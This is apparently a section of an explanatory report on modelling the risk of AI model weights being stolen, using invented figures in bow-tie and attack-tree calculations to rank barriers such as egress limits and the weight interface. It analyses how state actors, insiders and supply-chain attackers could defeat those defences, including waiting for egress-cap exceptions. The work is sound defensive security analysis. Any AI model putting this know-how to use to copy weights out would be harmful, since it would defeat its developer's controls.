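Every input in this example is invented, so the results are not estimates for any real developer. The perimeter is everything that keeps outsiders off the developer's network. The limits on copying out are the egress limit and its monitoring, plus the guards and blocked ports that stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

| Line | Attempts a year | Failure probabilities of the barriers | Thefts a year |
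|---|---|---|---|
| State intrusion | 1 | Perimeter 0.5, weight interface 0.3, limits on copying out 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Insider | 0.2 | Weight interface 0.2, limits on copying out 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Supply-chain compromise | 0.5 | Vendor checks 0.6, weight interface 0.3, limits on copying out 0.2 | 0.018 |
| Total | | | 0.056 |

On these figures the developer expects 0.056 thefts a year, or about one every 18 years. To find the load of the interface, the analyst sets its failure probability to 1 on every line. The state line then rises to 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 thefts a year, the insider line to 0.04 and the supply-chain line to 0.06. The total is 0.2, and dividing it by the original 0.056 gives a load of 3.6.

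| Barrier | Thefts a year without it | Load | Thefts a year if it failed half as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying out | 0.280 | 5.0 | 0.028 |
| Weight interface | 0.200 | 3.6 | 0.028 |
| Perimeter | 0.086 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| Vendor checks | 0.068 | 1.2 | 0.047 |

The limits on copying out and the interface have the highest loads because they are on all three lines. The perimeter and the vendor checks are each on only one.

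Load measures what the developer would lose if a barrier disappeared, not what it would gain by improving the barrier. Making the interface fail half as often would help exactly as much as making the limits on copying out fail half as often, although their loads differ. The analyst can therefore use load to decide which barriers to test most often and where to refuse exceptions, but should calculate the benefit of each proposed improvement separately.

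The loads of individual barriers also can't be added together to find the effect of losing several at once. If both the interface and the limits on copying out were removed, the developer would suffer one theft a year, 18 times the original rate. According to the dependency table, the same administrators could defeat both barriers.

### A shared weakness on the state line

These loads assume that the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that a state has a 5 percent chance of compromising something that all three barriers on its line share, such as the server firmware. By the common-cause formula, the line's theft rate rises from 0.03 to

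0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785.

The total for all three lines is then 0.1045, or one theft about every ten years.

The developer might respond by adding another barrier that fails 10 percent of the time. This would lower the line's rate only to 0.053 if the new barrier shares the weakness, but to 0.008, about a seventh of that, if it doesn't. Halving the chance of the shared compromise, without adding a barrier, would lower the rate to 0.054.

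### The right-hand side in numbers

Each number on the right is the share of the harm that gets past a barrier. These numbers are also invented, but they follow the earlier judgements that most mitigating barriers are weak against states.

| Barrier | A state uses the model | Criminals use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Response after detection | 0.95 | Not counted |
| Attribution | 0.9 | Not counted |
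| Limits built into the model | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Outside obstacles | Not counted | 0.4 |
| Harm that remains | 81% | 20% |

Attribution gets a little credit against a state because a government that knows who has the weights can prepare its defences and further restrict that state's access to chips. Leaving response out of the criminal column is a cautious assumption, since a fast warning may stop some attacks.

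Multiplying the state column slightly overstates how much the barriers reduce harm, because response and attribution both depend on somebody noticing the theft and so tend to fail together. If response failed every time attribution did, 86 percent of the harm would remain. The criminal column has a different problem, because it mixes two kinds of attack. If the built-in limit is a biology filter, 40 percent of the harm from cyberattacks remains.

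Together, the three barriers against state use reduce harm about as much as lowering the failure probability of the limits on copying out from 0.2 to 0.16 would on the state line. Against criminals, the barriers on the right-hand side cut harm by a factor of five, and the strongest barrier on the left cuts the number of thefts by the same factor. A developer that worries mainly about states should therefore spend most of its effort on prevention, while one that worries about criminals has good options both for preventing theft and for limiting the harm afterwards.

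The right-hand side also changes how much each line matters. The state line produces 1.7 times as many thefts as the supply-chain line. Suppose that states use the copies stolen on their own line, criminals use the copies stolen through suppliers, and both could do equal harm if there were no mitigating barriers. The state line then accounts for almost seven times as much of the remaining harm as the supply-chain line.

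### Which rankings survive

Since the inputs are guesses, the analyst should change them and see which conclusions hold. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Thefts a year | Copying out | Interface | Perimeter | Vendor checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Five times as many state attempts | 0.176 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Five times as many insider attempts | 0.088 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
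| Five times as many supply-chain attempts | 0.128 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Limits on copying out fail half the time | 0.140 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Insiders can always carry out a drive | 0.088 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5% common cause on the state line | 0.105 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In every row, the interface and the limits on copying out have higher loads than the perimeter and the vendor checks. This result is robust because it comes mostly from the shape of the diagram. Even a perfect perimeter, which no state could get through, would have a load of only 3.3, while the interface's would be 3.8, because the perimeter does nothing on the other two lines.

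The order of the top two is much less certain. Changing the number of attempts can't reverse it, because the limits on copying out fail 20 percent of the time on every line and the interface never fails less often than that. But the interface would have the higher load if the limits on copying out failed more than 28 percent of the time. They could easily fail that often, since the thief with a compressed copy in the earlier calculation beat a 1 megabit cap about half the time. The order of the bottom two is also uncertain, because it reverses if supply-chain attempts rise from 0.5 to more than 1.25 a year.

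The theft rate itself is the least reliable result. Suppose the analyst is unsure of every input and gives each one a range.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| State attempts a year | 0.3 | 3 |
| Insider attempts a year | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Supply-chain attempts a year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Perimeter fails | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Vendor checks fail | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Interface fails | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Limits on copying out fail | 0.1 | 0.5 |

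Thieves succeed about once in 450 years if every input is at the low end of its range, and about once a year if every input is at the high end. Each of these ranges is reasonable for a developer that has done few tests.

The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the extremes exaggerate the uncertainty. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, address this by asking experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each input and calculating the result. This produces a range of results, with a probability for each part of the range. For the bow-tie, the analyst could also record how often each barrier had the highest load. Reporting that the interface ranked first in 40 percent of the runs, for example, would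 show uncertainty that a single ranking leaves out.

Simulation shows how much uncertainty the inputs create in the result, but it can't correct wrong inputs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data on harm from AI exists to check such models against. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best methods for AI risk modelling.

### Agreement on measures, disagreement on load

The example may explain why RAND's experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones matter most. An expert can include a barrier just by believing that it sometimes stops a thief, but to rank it they must also estimate every barrier's failure probability and judge who will attack. Two experts could draw identical diagrams but disagree about which barrier matters most because one puts the failure probability of the limits on copying weights out at 0.2 and the other at 0.5.

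That disagreement is real, as the dispute over egress limits showed. The barrier with the highest load in the example is therefore also one of the most disputed, so the analyst should test it before relying on its top ranking.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important, meaning the basic systems through which a security team controls and monitors everything else. The bow-tie doesn't show these foundations as a barrier, so the calculation assigns them no load. They instead affect the chance of a common-cause failure, in which one compromise defeats several barriers at once. If poor foundations raise that chance from 1 to 5 percent, the state line's rate roughly doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08, even though the barriers on the line haven't changed.

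### Attackers who choose their route

The most serious objection to these numbers is that a thief, unlike a kitchen fire, studies the defences and picks the weakest line. The bow-tie calculation has the same form as a formula that American officials used after 2001 to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to estimate risk. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticises that formula because it leaves out correlations between its terms and doesn't show how best to divide a budget between defences. He also argues that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates.

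Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a defender's estimates can change what attackers do. Attackers who learn which attacks the defender considers most likely may avoid them, because the defender will have prepared for them, and this makes the estimate wrong. An estimate can also become self-fulfilling if unsure attackers try whatever the defender has ranked as most likely to succeed. This is another reason for a developer to keep its bow-tie secret.

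Secrecy solves only part of the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A would succeed 30 percent of the time and attack B 60 percent, and either could kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect attack B and put all the protection there. But if the attackers can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will go ahead with it 60 percent of the time and otherwise switch to A. Protecting only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000.

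The better choice depends on what the attackers can learn. If their research can't change the odds much, protecting only B is better. If they can investigate both attacks thoroughly, there is a 28 percent chance that they find that neither will work and give up. The defender doesn't know which case applies, so no single probability for attack A is right.

Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. The egress cap's average failure probability is irrelevant if the attacker is a state that can wait for the next exception to the cap.

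The objection changes the theft rate in the running example. A single attempt succeeds 3 percent of the time on the state line, 3.6 percent on the supply-chain line and 4 percent on the insider line. A state that knew this would recruit an engineer instead of breaking in, if it could find one willing to help. The theft rate would then rise from 0.056 to 0.066, and further improvements to the perimeter would not reduce it.

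As a remedy, Cox proposes a two-level calculation in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best outcome. Suppose the developer can reduce the failure probability of only one barrier, either the perimeter (from 0.5 to 0.25) or the limits on copying out (from 0.2 to 0.15). The table gives the total thefts a year for each choice.

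| Investment | The state breaks in | The state goes through a supplier | The state recruits an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better perimeter | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Better limits on copying out | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.050 |

The better perimeter looks very slightly preferable if the state's route is fixed, but limits on copying the weights out are clearly better once the state can choose its route, because they are on every route. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision, which limits the worst case over all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows.

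Recalculating the loads for a state that always takes its best route gives 5.0 for the limits on copying out, 4.5 for the interface, 1.5 for the vendor checks and 1.3 for the perimeter. This reverses the order of the bottom two but leaves the top two in place, because the example has the same two barriers on every line. In a diagram where each line had separate barriers, fixed probabilities could give a badly wrong ranking.

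### Separating attackers by class

Averages over different kinds of attacker can also mislead. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with attack B, but attack A has four times the overall success rate because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the totals will conclude that A is more likely to succeed and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push attackers towards B, the success rate within each group will roughly double.

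The same problem affects the state line. Its barriers' failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could be averages over operations of very different quality. Suppose that one state attempt in ten is a top-priority operation, OC5 on RAND's scale, against which the barriers fail with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. For the averages to stay the same, the probabilities for the other nine must be about 0.46, 0.24 and 0.14.

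| State operations | Attempts a year | All three barriers fail | Thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority (OC5) | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |
| Standard (OC4) | 0.9 | 1.6% | 0.014 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.065 |

Each barrier's average failure probability is unchanged, but the line's rate more than doubles, from 0.03 to 0.065, because a team good enough to get past one barrier is usually good enough to get past the next. More than three-quarters of the thefts now come from a tenth of the attempts. Against those attempts, the limits on copying the weights out have a load of only 1.4, compared with about 7 against standard operations.

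Calculating each class separately is a good reply to part of the objection because it removes misleading averages with little extra work. But the analyst still needs to estimate how many attempts of each class to expect, and a state can still move between lines.

Brown and Cox debated this limit with Ezell, one of the researchers who had defended the conventional approach. Ezell argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. This is correct, but it weakens estimates of what attackers will do more than estimates of how well barriers work, because a developer can test its own interface three hundred times but can't run a comparable test of a foreign government's intentions.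 Brown and Cox accept that whether probabilistic risk assessment is useful "depends on how it is done".

### Joining the bow-tie to attack trees

Engineers can model deliberate attackers within a bow-tie by attaching attack trees to it. *A new approach that considers cyber security within industrial risk analysis* proposed this combination for the computers that control industrial plants. The attack tree shows an attacker's alternatives, which the bow-tie's single threat line hides.

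*Integrated management of safety and security barriers in chemical plants* (Yuan, Reniers and Yang, 2024) explains how to add attacks to a bow-tie. For each event that an attack could also cause, the analyst attaches a small tree whose two inputs are how often somebody attempts the attack and how likely an attempt is to succeed. In the running example, "the egress cap is too high" could have an innocent cause, such as an engineer forgetting to restore the cap after a transfer, or a malicious one, such as an intruder changing the setting.

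An OR gate in a fault tree adds the probabilities of its inputs and subtracts the overlap, while an OR gate in an attack tree takes the highest probability (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021, *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*). For one attempt on each of the three lines, the fault tree gives a 10 percent chance of at least one theft. The attack tree gives 4 percent, the chance on the insider line, because it assumes one attacker who takes the best route. An analyst who adds the probabilities is assuming separate attackers, or one attacker with the time and money to try all three lines.

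Yuan and colleagues then convert the whole diagram into a Bayesian network, which can handle an event that appears in several places. They use ranges for uncertain inputs, including how much the attackers know, and look for the factors that affect the result most. For the state line, the network would have one entry for the server firmware, linked to all three barriers. The security team could then update the estimate during an attack. Suppose they discover that the perimeter and the interface have both failed. With the 5 percent common cause, the chance that the limits on copying out will fail too rises from 20 percent to 41 percent, because two failures together make a shared compromise more likely. That would justify disconnecting the servers immediately.

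The improvement has limits. The simplified trees still need an estimate of the number of attempts, the input Brown and Cox trust least. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a hypothetical plant. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 formal methods for analysing accidents and attacks together and concluded that the interaction between the two is "still ill-understood", because the methods mostly merge existing diagrams without adding anything to represent it. Jackson and colleagues say that Bayesian networks are hard to scale and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. For a diagram with three lines and a handful of barriers, a spreadsheet in which the attacker picks the best line may provide most of the benefit.

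### When nothing fails

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, objects that bow-ties, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment all treat an accident as a chain of failures that a barrier can interrupt. She writes that in complicated systems run by software, losses increasingly come from bad interactions between parts that each work as designed. Barriers also weaken for reasons that a chain of failures does not show. The chemical plant in Bhopal had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and pressure to save money had undermined them.

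Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives instructions based on its model of the system, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Analysts use STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, to find instructions that would be dangerous if the controller gave them at the wrong time, for too long or not at all.

Weights could easily be stolen even when every program follows its instructions and every person makes a reasonable decision with the information available. Suppose a research manager asks for a higher egress cap so that a checkpoint can move to a second data centre. The security team approves the request and lists the transfer as authorised, so the software raises the cap and the monitoring system will ignore the transfer. But the team in charge of the second data centre has postponed its opening and told only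 the manager. The cap stays high for a week with nobody watching, and an intruder uses it to copy out the weights. On the bow-tie, the analyst could only write that the limits on copying out had failed. STPA would lead the analyst to ask who tells the security team when a transfer is postponed.

Supporters of the bow-tie can reply that it can record some of this. The exception is a degradation factor, and a management entry in the dependency table would show that one decision affected both the cap and the monitoring. Hartsell and colleagues accept that bow-ties describe only linear chains and can't represent complex interactions, but consider them sufficient for many common hazards. These replies work only if somebody has already thought of the interaction, and STPA is better at finding it.

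STPA doesn't produce a theft rate or a load, because in STAMP risk depends on how well the controls enforce the rules rather than on the probability of failures. A developer with money for one improvement still needs a way to choose it. Leveson created STAMP and has an interest in its success, and she says scientific comparisons with the older tools are only beginning. Her paper is about industrial accidents rather than theft, but its argument about organisations applies to both. She presents her approach as an extension of the old assumptions, so an analyst can reasonably use STPA to look for missing causes and shared controls, then add those causes to the bow-tie and use it to compare the barriers.

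### Can prevention hold against a top-priority state operation?

The dispute that affects the state line most is over whether any barriers can stop an OC5 operation. RAND's experts ranged from those who thought SL3 was enough to those who thought nothing was. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

Suppose the developer wants at least an 80 percent chance of stopping one top-priority operation that lasts two years. With the invented failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the chance is only about 50 percent. The optimists' best argument is that many weak barriers can add up. If each of the eight independent layers that RAND recommends for SL5 stopped only one such operation in five, all eight would fail together with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, and the developer would meet its target without a single strong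 layer. Also, even a skilled thief can't move a terabyte through a connection that is physically too slow to carry it in two years.

The pessimists can answer that the layers won't be independent. If the state has a 20 percent chance of finding something that defeats all eight at once, such as a flaw in every chip or an insider with enough authority, the operation succeeds 33 percent of the time. Adding more layers that share the weakness would never bring this below 20 percent. The weights also have to stay in use, which rules out the safest storage. And a company under commercial pressure may reject full isolation and strict control of suppliers, adopt something cheaper, and describe the result as equivalent.

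RAND's scores give OC5 attackers a good chance on most routes, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that SL3 is enough, although the scores assume a target with only basic security. Barriers can still help against these attackers, because the theft rate depends on the number of attempts as well as on each operation's chance of success. Even the most capable states reserve top-priority operations for a handful of targets. Suppose that the developer's barriers stop every standard operation but no top-priority one, and that a state is willing to mount a top-priority operation against this developer once in ten years. The theft rate on the state line is then 0.1 a year. Without the barriers, a standard operation would be enough, and the state could steal every new model the developer trained.
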